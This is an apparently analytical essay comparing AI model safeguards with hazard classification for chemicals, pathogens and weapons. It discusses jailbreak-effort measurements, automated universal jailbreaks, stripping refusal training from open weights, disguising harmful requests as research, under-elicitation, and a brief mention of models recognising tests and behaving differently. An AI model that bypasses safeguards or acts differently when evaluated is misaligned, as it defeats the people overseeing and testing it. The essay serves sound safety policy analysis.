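The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the body behind the Zero Energy test, measures safeguards by how much effort it takes to bypass them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and over 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, in the newer one. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than the expert.

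AISI has nonetheless found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Simple, widely known methods still worked against some recent systems, and protection was usually weaker outside biology. How hard a system was to break depended on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

The UK AI Security Institute also tests safeguards together with their developers, and reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company used such findings, including a universal jailbreak, to improve its filters. In May 2026, the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that also covers safeguard testing.

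One weakness of measuring safeguards in hours of effort is that tools can reduce the hours needed. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers acquire something similar, work that takes an expert seven hours may instead require only a modest computing bill. The curve $E(r)$ in a safety case would then be out of date even though the safeguards had not changed. A reactor's vents also age, but engineers can look up the rate. Clymer and colleagues allow for new attack tools by testing continuously, which works only if testers get the tools as soon as attackers do.

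### Outside the developer's control

All these replies depend on the developer running the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own computers, including someone who intends harm. AISI reports that basic techniques can then remove refusal training cheaply, and that users can leave out the separate filters. The developer can't ban users, see what they ask or repair a weakness in copies they already have.

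The probability of failure on demand has no useful meaning for such a model, because the person making the demand decides whether there is a safety function. The hazard remains, and the developer can reduce it only before release, by trying to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Stolen weights have the same effect. Anthropic's February report says that its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. For the most capable attackers, then, the safety case depends on the security of the weights, which jailbreak testing does not examine.

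Openly released models also limit what safeguards on other models can achieve. AISI put the best open models four to eight months behind the leading closed models in late 2025. A good filter on a closed model may therefore only delay the spread of a capability. AISI still thinks the delay is worthwhile because governments and scientists can use the time to prepare.

Even when the developer keeps control of the weights, the translation into a safety function fails if a harmful request looks harmless. The reactor's safety function works because a runaway reaction produces heat, which a thermometer can detect, but the text of a request need not reveal what its author wants. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Such a request involves no jailbreak, and the classifier may be working exactly as specified in its constitution.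 A test that counted the classifier's misses would leave this one out, because the testers use only requests that somebody has already recognised as harmful.

Developers can respond by checking the person instead of the text. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after vetting them by hand, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. This lets biologists work, and it would allow a stricter filter for everyone else. But the safety function for exempt users is then a judgement about people instead of a program that anyone can test 198,000 times, and a well-credentialed scientist who intended harm would pass the vetting.

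## Chemicals and pathogens classified by what they can do

A developer can guard a dangerous ability with filters, bans and vetting without working out how dangerous it is. Chemical regulators start with how dangerous a substance is. They classify it by its intrinsic hazard, meaning the hazard it has by its nature, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Cyanide gets the same classification in a sealed drum in a locked store as in an open jar on a kitchen table, and nothing has to fail for it to be classified as hazardous.

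### A lethal dose of 40 milligrams

Many countries base their chemical labels on the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023). Before the system existed, a substance could count as flammable in one country but not in another. American workplace law takes the same approach as the GHS. Under the text reproduced in ILPI's *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)*, hazard classification considers "only the intrinsic hazardous properties of chemicals".

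The usual measure for poisons that people might swallow is the LD50, the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that kills half of a group of test animals.

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Wording on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Danger: toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Warning: harmful if swallowed |
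| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning: may be harmful if swallowed |

A substance with an LD50 of 40 mg/kg falls in Category 2, so its label carries a skull and crossbones. If people reacted as the test animals did, a dose of 2.8 grams would kill about half of adults weighing 70 kilograms.

Diluting the substance changes the category. If ingredient $i$ makes up $C_i$ per cent of a mixture and has an acute toxicity estimate of $\text{ATE}_i$ (here, its LD50), then

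$$\frac{100}{\text{ATE}_{\text{mix}}} = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{\text{ATE}_i}$$

The formula excludes water. For a 10% solution of the example substance, the right-hand side is 10/40, which gives the mixture an estimate of 400 mg/kg and puts it in Category 4. A person would have to drink ten times as much of the solution as of the pure substance to get the same dose of the poison.

Exposure is considered only after classification. The United Nations text gives the basic formula as hazard × exposure = risk, and leaves decisions such as workplace exposure limits to national authorities. It also doesn't call for hazard labels on medicines at the point where a patient takes them, because a drug regulator has already judged the risk of the prescribed dose.

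### Ten tonnes of chlorine

The amount of a dangerous substance on a site can trigger legal duties. The EU's Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical accident in 1976, sets two thresholds for each substance it lists. For chlorine they are 10 and 25 tonnes.

A site with 9 tonnes of chlorine is below both thresholds. At 10 tonnes it enters the lower tier, and its operator must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it enters the upper tier, which also requires a safety report and emergency plans. According to Molé, the 2012 revision also required lower-tier sites to inform the public and the authorities to cooperate in testing the emergency plans around upper-tier sites.

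An operator cannot escape these duties by keeping two toxic substances just below their separate thresholds. If a site holds $q_i$ tonnes of substance $i$ and the threshold is $Q_i$, the duties apply when

$$\sum_i \frac{q_i}{Q_i} \ge 1$$

The lower threshold for bromine is 20 tonnes. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 10 of bromine scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it is in the lower tier.

Nobody has to estimate the chance of a leak before the duties begin, whereas the reactor calculation under IEC 61508 could not set a target without a rate of runaways. But the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. An operator who cuts a chlorine stock from 26 tonnes to 24 leaves the upper tier, though a leak would be almost as bad and more frequent deliveries may move some of the danger onto the road.

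For AI models, the closest equivalent to tonnage is training computation, which the EU uses to presume systemic risk. But two models trained with the same amount of computation may contain very different knowledge about poisons. Copying a model adds no knowledge, and answering a question doesn't use any up. Pathogens are a closer comparison than chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large amount from a single vial.

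### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists sort pathogens into four risk groups, also called hazard groups. Labster's *Hazard group* defines Group 1 as organisms unlikely to cause disease. Group 2 organisms can cause disease but are unlikely to spread through the community. Group 3 organisms cause serious disease and may spread, though a treatment or preventive measure usually exists. Group 4 organisms, such as Ebola virus, cause serious disease that usually has no treatment or preventive measure.

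So a pathogen's group depends partly on the defences available against it. If researchers develop a good vaccine, the case for putting a virus in Group 4 weakens even though the virus hasn't changed. The danger of a model that can break into networks also depends on other people's defences, and would fall if most companies patched their software promptly.

Biosafety levels describe laboratories, not organisms. At level 1, people work at an open bench. Level 2 adds measures such as ventilated cabinets for work that could put droplets in the air, and level 3 adds controlled airflow and tighter access. At level 4, researchers wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets.

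The World Health Organization (WHO) moved away from matching the four risk groups to the four laboratory levels by number in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020). Earlier editions had led people to believe that an organism's risk group directly determined the laboratory it needed. According to WHO, the risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people doing it. A researcher who grows tuberculosis bacteria in quantity and turns them into a mist needs much stronger protection than a technician who tests a sample for the same bacteria in a sealed cartridge.

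The manual therefore sets core requirements for every laboratory and adds measures according to a risk assessment. Material on levels 2 and 3 now comes under "heightened control measures" and material on level 4 under "maximum containment measures", according to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*. American rules may also give the risk groups less prominence, since NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards and move the risk-group lists into supplementary material.

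WHO still defines the hazard as the biological agent itself. Its manual cites a review of recent laboratory infections, which found that human factors, rather than malfunctions of engineering controls, had caused most of them. An analyst who looked only for failed cabinets and air filters would have missed most of the causes, such as needlestick injuries and poor training. WHO treats deliberate acts, including theft and misuse, separately under "biosecurity".

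### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some experiments create a hazard when they work as intended. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism so that it can do something new, such as infect another species. They may do this to predict how a virus will evolve or to design a vaccine in advance.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), dated 20 July, sets out the current American rules. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or a vaccine, changing the hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban covers research that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of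 achieving one of these outcomes.

If research only has the potential to produce one of these outcomes, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who find that funded work may have produced such an outcome must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

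Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from regulating a limited list of pathogens to regulating research by its potential consequences. The new definition can cover an organism nobody has made yet, which a list can't, but it requires more judgement and is harder to apply. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, a society of microbiologists, objects that stopping these kinds of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

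The transition is unfinished. CIDRAP gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start, but agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. An earlier suspension of federally funded work that might qualify stays in force until the guidance and the review body are in place. For now, the ban does not cover privately funded research.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts most work done purely on computers. A federally funded scientist may use software to design a new form of a virus, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but the policy applies once the proposal includes making it. For AI in biology, the White House will convene a group to monitor developments. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with a funding ban. The policy thus treats laboratory work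 as the dangerous step. That is sensible while turning a design into a living organism remains difficult, but less so if a model can also guide someone through the laboratory work.

### The AI companies' thresholds

AI developers have written something like hazard categories for their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. The companies revise these policies as they learn more, so the wording below dates from that month.

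| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold for weapons | "High": helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | "Uplift level 1": helps people with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale | "CBRN-3": significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and use them |
| Higher threshold | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | None quoted by METR | "CBRN-4": substantially helps a state weapons programme with moderate resources |
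| Baseline for comparison | Tools available in 2021 | The same scenario without generative AI | Not specified in the definition |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. All three policies also list cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research as threats. Google DeepMind's policy adds harmful manipulation and misalignment.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions resemble chemical categories because they describe what the model enables a certain kind of person to do. Google DeepMind's first threshold refers to expected harm, so it already includes a judgement about how often people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do. Two companies could test the same model and agree on its abilities but disagree about whether it had reached that threshold.

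An older model's rating can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Because OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, a model rated "High" keeps its rating even after dozens of rivals match its capabilities. Under the EU's relative test, the same model could eventually drop out of the top class. Meta defined its thresholds by what a model would "uniquely enable", so a rival's release might lower the rating of a Meta model that had not changed. A poison, by contrast, stays in Category 2 regardless of how many other poisons are on sale.

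The consequences of classification also resemble those in chemical law. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures", much as regulators classify chlorine without considering the tank that holds it.

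### Measuring an ability

Chemical tests have errors too. One laboratory might find an LD50 of 40 mg/kg and another 55, which would move the substance from Category 2 to Category 3. But such errors go in both directions, so repeating the test brings the average closer to the true value.

A model's measured ability depends on how hard the testers try to draw it out, which AI researchers call elicitation. Let $c(m)$ be the model's score with method $m$, let $M$ be the set of methods the testers tried, and let $c^*$ be the score the best possible method would give. Apart from chance, the testers find

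$$\hat{c} = \max_{m \in M} c(m) \le c^*$$

Testing a model with too few methods can only underestimate what it can do. Suppose a model scores 40% with simple instructions, 60% with software tools and 75% after some extra training, and the threshold is 70%. Testers who stop at the second method will place the model below the threshold, and repeating that method won't correct the error. In the Booz Allen hacking tests, for example, a cheap harness closed most of what had seemed a large gap between models.

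In METR's comparison, seven of the twelve policies include a commitment to full elicitation. Magic and xAI had capability thresholds but no such commitment. A capability threshold without that commitment is like a toxicity limit with no rule for the dose given to test animals.

The GHS accepts any scientifically sound, validated test method for health hazards, but it ties its criteria for physical hazards, such as explosives, to particular tests. AI developers mostly design or commission their own tests, so two companies' reports that a model is "below the threshold" may mean different things.

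Chemicals and models also differ in how stable their hazards are. The GHS lets a manufacturer assume that an untested batch is about as toxic as a tested batch of the same product, unless there is reason to expect significant variation. This assumption works better for copies of one model, since the files are identical, but it fails when the developer updates the model or somebody connects it to new tools. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which a chemical can't do.

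A chemical can be classified as hazardous and still have legitimate uses, which weakens the objection that the analogy fails because capable AI models have legitimate uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water because it reacts readily with living tissue, which is also why it damages lungs. Regulators classify it as toxic, but waterworks still use it because the classification imposes duties, not a ban. A model that finds flaws in PHP could likewise be classified as hazardous and still be valuable to the people repairing PHP. However, chemical law can control a physical quantity, and AI developers mostly have no equivalent. A waterworks can order just the chlorine it needs, but a developer cannot supply a security team with just enough hacking ability for one audit.

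### Processed meat and tobacco

Some toxicologists object to regulation based on hazard alone, and they most often criticise the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO. IARC sorts agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer in people. Its categories are "carcinogenic to humans" (Group 1), "probably carcinogenic" (2A), "possibly carcinogenic" (2B) and "not classifiable" (3).

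In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking. The WHO's question-and-answer page on the decision cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco. *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded and serve neither science nor society* (Boobis, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) criticizes the same approach for putting processed meat in a category with mustard gas, and calls for assessments that take account of potency and exposure.

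Aspartame, an artificial sweetener, shows how much the two kinds of answer can differ. In July 2023 IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic. On the same day, a committee run jointly by the WHO and the UN's food agency left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. At that limit, a 70-kilogram adult could have 2,800 milligrams a day, or 9 to 14 cans of diet drink at 200 to 300 milligrams a can. The two findings are compatible because IARC was judging whether aspartame could cause cancer at all, while the committee was judging how much a person could safely consume.

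The dispute matters more when a hazard classification decides what people may sell. EU law generally bars approval of a pesticide ingredient classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen unless exposure would be negligible. Critics say such rules deprive farmers of useful products that would have done little harm at realistic doses. Supporters reply that nobody controls the dose once a product is on thousands of farms, and that exposure estimates often come from the companies seeking approval. Even the GHS partly allows for the critics' view, since an annex covers labelling consumer products by the likelihood of injury.

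#### Both sides applied to models

The case for hazard-based rules is stronger for AI models than for sweeteners. Exposure to aspartame changes slowly, with people's habits, while exposure to a model's dangerous knowledge can change in a day if someone publishes a jailbreak or steals the weights. A rating that assumed good safeguards would then be wrong just when people needed it. Regulators also have surveys of how much diet drink people consume, but no comparable data on how many people want a biological weapon.

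The objection that regulating by hazard alone can be costly and disproportionate still has merit. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and one gives access to 200 vetted laboratories while the other publishes the weights. A hazard rating treats the models alike, though the published one is far harder to control. If the rating alone decided what each developer could do, the rules would give the first developer no reason to restrict access.

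The complaint about processed meat and tobacco applies less to the AI thresholds. IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence and ignore potency, whereas OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" rank the ability itself, like the GHS categories for poisons. But when a developer applies a rating because its tests could not rule the ability out, the model gets the same rating as models that have plainly demonstrated it. IARC's groups keep such cases separate. A developer could do so too by recording the strength of the evidence alongside the rating, as "shown", "probable" or "not ruled out".

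In chemical law, whether an operator has to do anything depends on the hazard, and how much the operator has to do depends partly on a study of exposure. Rules for AI models could work the same way. Reaching a capability threshold would trigger the duty to write a safety case, which would take account of who has access to the model. The weaker the estimates of exposure, the more cautiously the threshold has to be set.

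### What you don't have can't leak

Classification and safeguards leave the hazard in place. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued for removing it in *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978). An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people in 1974. The plant held a large amount of hot, flammable liquid, partly because only a small share of it reacted on each pass through the reactors and the rest had to go through again. The industry usually responded to such dangers by adding alarms and shut-off valves. Kletz wanted engineers to ask first whether the plant needed so much of the liquid.

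This became known as inherently safer design. Engineers can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so there are fewer ways to make a mistake. These measures have no probability of failure on demand, because they don't have to act at the critical moment.

The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India became the standard example. In 1984 it leaked methyl isocyanate, a poisonous intermediate, and thousands of people died. The plant had a refrigeration system, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it, but all three were out of service or inadequate that night. Kletz pointed out that storing the intermediate was convenient but not essential. Reacting the same raw materials in a different order would have made the same pesticide without producing methyl isocyanate, although that route still used phosgene,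 another poisonous gas.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

For an AI model, the equivalent of keeping less chlorine is to leave dangerous material out of its training text. Feakins and colleagues doubted that developers could remove all of it, because there is too much data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much filtering could achieve.

The team filtered the training data in two stages. They first used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might concern biological threats. They then ran a classifier on the difficult cases to determine which to remove. The classifier required more computation than the term list but ran on only a small part of the data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch, with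 and without the material the filter had removed.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They also tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training and 300 million tokens (fragments of words), equivalent to more than 2,000 long books. Models protected by methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much. The result matters most for models with published weights, because other safeguards are easy to remove from them.

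A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as through a search tool. A plant that stopped storing a poison but had it piped in on request would have the same problem. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering also withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers who need it, unless the developer keeps an unfiltered version for vetted users. That version would need all the guards the filtering was meant to replace.

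#### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

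The removal undid about a sixth of the new model's improvement over its predecessor. The model had gained 57.5 points, and the removal lowered its score by 9.5 points, which doubled the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot's customers still got a model that was far better at hacking than the one they had before.

The two results most likely differ because the biological tests depended heavily on particular facts, which a filter can find and remove. Breaking into a network depends more on general skill at programming and problem-solving, which customers pay for. A developer could hardly remove every text that teaches a model to read code carefully. Filtering may also become less effective in biology as models improve, if planning and troubleshooting become more important than recalling facts about a particular pathogen.

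Moonshot also gave up the chance to add guards later when it released the model's weights. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that they became public on 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power can now train the model on the filtered-out material, and every copy has whatever hacking ability remained after the filtering.

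## Bombs and nuclear weapons: safety when harm is the purpose

Removing a dangerous ability works only if the customer can do without it, and an army needs its bombs to explode. Armies still employ safety engineers to work on bombs, because a bomb can also kill the people who store, carry and load it.

In the United States, weapons safety engineers follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in "unintentional" death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. The word "unintentional" makes their work possible because it excludes the harm a weapon is meant to cause, such as the deaths of soldiers inside a bomb's target. A bomb that goes off while a crew is loading it is still a mishap of the worst kind.

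The standard defines a hazard as any actual or possible condition that could lead to an "unplanned event" with such results. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explains that the working group added "unplanned" to emphasise that mishaps are not usually planned. The group made an exception for environmental damage, which counts as a mishap even if the event was planned, so that environmental specialists could use the same method. For example, groundwater pollution from routine, planned firing on a test range is a mishap.

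Under MIL-STD-882E, a mishap does not require a fault. Some shoulder-fired rocket launchers blow hot gas out of the back with every shot, which can kill a soldier standing behind one even when the launcher works correctly. That death is a mishap because nobody intended it. The standard also defines "hazardous material" as anything that could cause harm because of its chemical, physical, toxic or biological nature, which includes the explosive itself. It therefore covers harm from working equipment, but not harm that somebody meant to cause.

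### A fire in the bomb store

Suppose a fire in a storage building could detonate the bombs inside. Engineers first assign the hazard to one of four severity categories. Detonation could kill someone, so they rate it Catastrophic, the highest category.

They then choose a probability level. Suppose each bomb has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in a fire during its life, and half of those fires would set it off. The chance of a mishap is then 1 in 20,000 per bomb. The Department of Defense generally reserves "Improbable" for chances below one in a million, so this entry is Remote, one level higher. In a stock of 20,000 bombs we would expect one such detonation, which fits the standard's description of Remote for a whole inventory as unlikely but reasonable to expect.

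The two ratings together give a risk level, which determines who may accept the risk. The table shows the results for a Catastrophic mishap, with the officials Rodriguez lists.

| Probability of a Catastrophic mishap | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, Probable or Occasional | High | The acquisition executive of the service or agency |
| Remote | Serious | The program executive office |
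| Improbable | Medium | The program manager |
| Eliminated | None | Nobody needs to |

The storage fire is therefore a Serious risk. Suppose the engineers switch to a less sensitive explosive, which usually burns in a fire and detonates only once in 200 fires. A detonation would be just as deadly, so the severity stays the same, but the chance falls to 1 in 2 million per bomb, which is Improbable. The risk becomes Medium, and the program manager can now accept it without going to a more senior official.

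The Catastrophic category starts at a single death, or at 10 million dollars of damage. If the engineers spread the bombs over ten buildings, a detonation might kill two people instead of fifty, but the hazard would still be rated Catastrophic. The S3 rating for cars in ISO 26262 has the same weakness. This weakness matters more for weapons than for cars, and would matter even more for an AI model that could contribute to an epidemic.

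#### Why a warning sign never eliminates a hazard

The less sensitive explosive is one of several possible measures. The standard ranks them by effectiveness, in what it calls the order of precedence:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Change the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe. The new explosive belongs here.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as sprinklers.
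4. Add warning devices, such as a smoke alarm.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The first step resembles inherently safer design in the chemical industry. Engineers can rarely apply it to a weapon's intended function, but they can often apply it to other parts, for instance by replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid.

The department added "Eliminated" as a separate probability level in the 2012 edition, for hazards that are no longer present. Under the standard, no amount of doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment can move a hazard to that level. If better training halved the number of fires in the example, the chance of a mishap would fall from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, which is still Remote. Even a tenfold improvement would leave the explosive in the building, and the training would work only as long as people remembered and followed it. For Catastrophic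 and Critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on measures of the fifth kind alone.

An AI developer could adopt this rule unchanged. Terms of use that forbid weapons research are equivalent to warning signs. Refusal training and filters are engineered features, which can greatly lower the chance of harm but leave the knowledge in the model. Under the military rule, a developer could not list a capability as "eliminated" if it had only added safeguards.

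The 2012 edition also dropped the concept of residual risk, partly because it encouraged programmes to "close" hazards. Rodriguez reports that once a hazard was closed, people stopped looking for ways to reduce it further. That is a good reason not to close the entry for a model's hacking ability when the first set of safeguards passes its tests.

### A stolen grenade

Suppose someone steals a hand grenade from an army depot and throws it at a crowd, killing several people. Because the grenade worked as its designers intended, an engineer who tries to enter the event in the hazard log will have trouble filling in the first column.

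The deaths were intentional, because the thief wanted them. Whether the event was unplanned depends on whose plan counts, since the thief planned it and the army did not. The same difficulty arises with another military definition of a mishap, used for reporting accidents and quoted in a Department of the Air Force glossary, which includes the word "unplanned" but does not mention intention. The glossary also has a looser term, "incident", for injury or damage that does not qualify as a mishap, and this can include planned events.

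An engineer could instead enter the theft in the log. The army did not intend to lose the grenade, and the loss of equipment counts as a mishap. But a grenade costs far less than 100,000 dollars, so judged by the loss of property alone, its theft would be Negligible, the lowest severity. The theft would then rank below a forklift accident that keeps a worker at home for a day.

The most generous reading takes the army's point of view throughout. The army intended none of the deaths, so they were unintentional, and the entry is Catastrophic. This is a reasonable extension of the definition, but the rest of the method doesn't work against the thief. Nearly every measure that makes the grenade safer for soldiers leaves it just as useful to the thief, because both operate it in the same way. The safety pin stops the grenade from going off when someone drops it, but the thief pulls it out. A less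 sensitive explosive protects the depot in a fire but doesn't protect the crowd, and the thief already knows what a warning label would say.

A better lock on the depot, a count of the grenades every evening, and checks on the people who have keys would help. Armies do all of these things, mostly as part of security.

### Civilian harm and the 2023 change

A bomb that works exactly as designed can also kill people its users never meant to hurt. In August 2022 the US Secretary of Defense approved a plan to reduce civilian harm that included updating MIL-STD-882E. The department issued the update as Change 1 on 27 September 2023, and Hales (2023) describes it in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*.

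The change defines civilian harm as civilian casualties, and damage to objects that are not military targets, resulting from military operations during hostilities. The definition does not include the words "unintentional" or "unplanned". Program managers and contractors must now consider civilian harm when they list the requirements that apply to a new system. The plan behind the change suggests features that could help, such as a way to abort an attack after launch or reduce the force of the explosion.

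This brings the standard closer to covering harm from a weapon in normal use, but Hales's list of changes does not include the definition of a mishap. The standard now lists civilian harm as a source of requirements, alongside noise limits and pollution rules. The new definition of civilian harm covers only military operations, so it still excludes the thief's grenade.

GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still lists Change 1 as the current version. Federal agencies must use non-government standards where practical, so the working group first looked for a replacement. According to Hales, it considered 31 candidates, found one worth evaluating and rejected it, partly because it lacked a mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical group had by then identified 62 gaps in the standard. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, would follow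 only if the working group recommended a revision and a higher council approved it.

### Nuclear surety

For nuclear weapons, the American military does not leave the thief to another department. It uses the term "surety" for safety, security and control together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), also known as Instruction 3150.02, sets four standards. They call for measures to:

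1. prevent weapons involved in accidents or incidents, or weapons that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear explosion;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or when a competent authority directs it;
3. prevent anyone from doing these things by accident, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. prevent unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised arming, launch or release.

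The first and third standards cover hazards like the storage fire. The second covers the thief, along with an officer who decides to start a war alone. Under this second surety standard, the engineer has to know whether the person had authority, rather than whether they meant to cause the harm, as MIL-STD-882E requires. Under the instruction, the President is the sole authority for the use of American nuclear weapons.

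The instruction treats safety, security and control as interrelated, and forbids decisions about one that ignore the effect on the others. This is the opposite of the proposal to move malevolent acts out of IEC 61508 on the grounds that safety and security belong in separate documents. The military has a practical reason for its rule, since a stronger lock might need a new electrical connection into the weapon, and lightning could enter through that connection.

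### Which requirements have numbers

The US Department of Energy designs and builds the country's nuclear weapons. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order dated 5 August, sets out the requirements that designs must meet. Only some of these requirements contain probabilities.

| What the requirement covers | Limit in the public text |
|---|---|
| Premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
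| Premature nuclear detonation in an accident or other abnormal conditions | One in a million per accident or exposure |
| Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point | One in a million |
| Unintended detonation while people work on a weapon | No probability, but two independent measures against every credible scenario |
| Deliberate unauthorised use | No probability, but measures to prevent or delay it |

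The first two limits apply before the weapon has received the signals that enable it. They can be combined into a limit for a whole stockpile. With $N$ weapons and $A$ accidents over their lifetimes, the expected number of premature detonations must not exceed

$$N \times 10^{-9} + A \times 10^{-6}$$

For a hypothetical stockpile of 5,000 weapons that has ten serious accidents, this comes to 0.000015, or about 1 in 67,000. The ten accidents account for two thirds of that.

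The limit for accidents is a kind of probability of failure on demand, with the accident as the demand. It is ten times stricter than the lowest target that IEC 61508 allows engineers to set for a single safety-related system on a chemical reactor. Designers meet this limit mainly with passive barriers that need no power or working computer. They isolate the detonation circuits from stray electricity, make sure that vital parts fail in a fire before the barriers do, and choose an enabling signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.

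Suppose the barrier opens only for one particular sequence of 24 pulses, each either long or short. There are $2^{24}$ possible sequences, almost 17 million, so a random burst of electricity from a damaged cable has about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching. That figure applies to accidental signals but not to deliberate ones, because someone who has stolen the sequence is certain to match it.

This probably explains why the last row of the table has no probability, although the order does not give a reason. For deliberate unauthorised use, the Department of Energy instead specifies, in a classified attachment, how long the equipment in a weapon must delay an intruder. Each requirement has a threshold value, which a design must meet, and an objective, which it should aim for. The delay depends on the intruder's skill and tools, but engineers can measure it by having experts attack the device,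 without estimating how often anyone will try.

The order also uses different verbs for the two kinds of threat. New weapons "must" have features that prevent a nuclear detonation after an accident or an unauthorised act, but "should" have features that prevent deliberate unauthorised use after a malevolent act. IEC 61508 similarly requires engineers to consider sabotage but only recommends what to do next. The nuclear order is much stricter, because another paragraph requires every new design to include features that preclude or delay an unauthorised detonation. The department admits that "prevent" implies a certainty nobody can guarantee.

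### Use control

The features that delay an intruder are part of use control. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a companion order, defines use control as systems, devices or procedures that ensure timely authorised use while preventing or delaying unauthorised detonation. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon.

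Use control can therefore fail by opening the lock for the wrong person or keeping it shut for the right one. The Department of Energy's surety order calls the second failure "denial of authorized use" and defines it to include sabotage that alters how a weapon works or merely makes it seem faulty. Filters on AI models involve the same trade-off, because those meant to stop misuse can also block a vaccine researcher.

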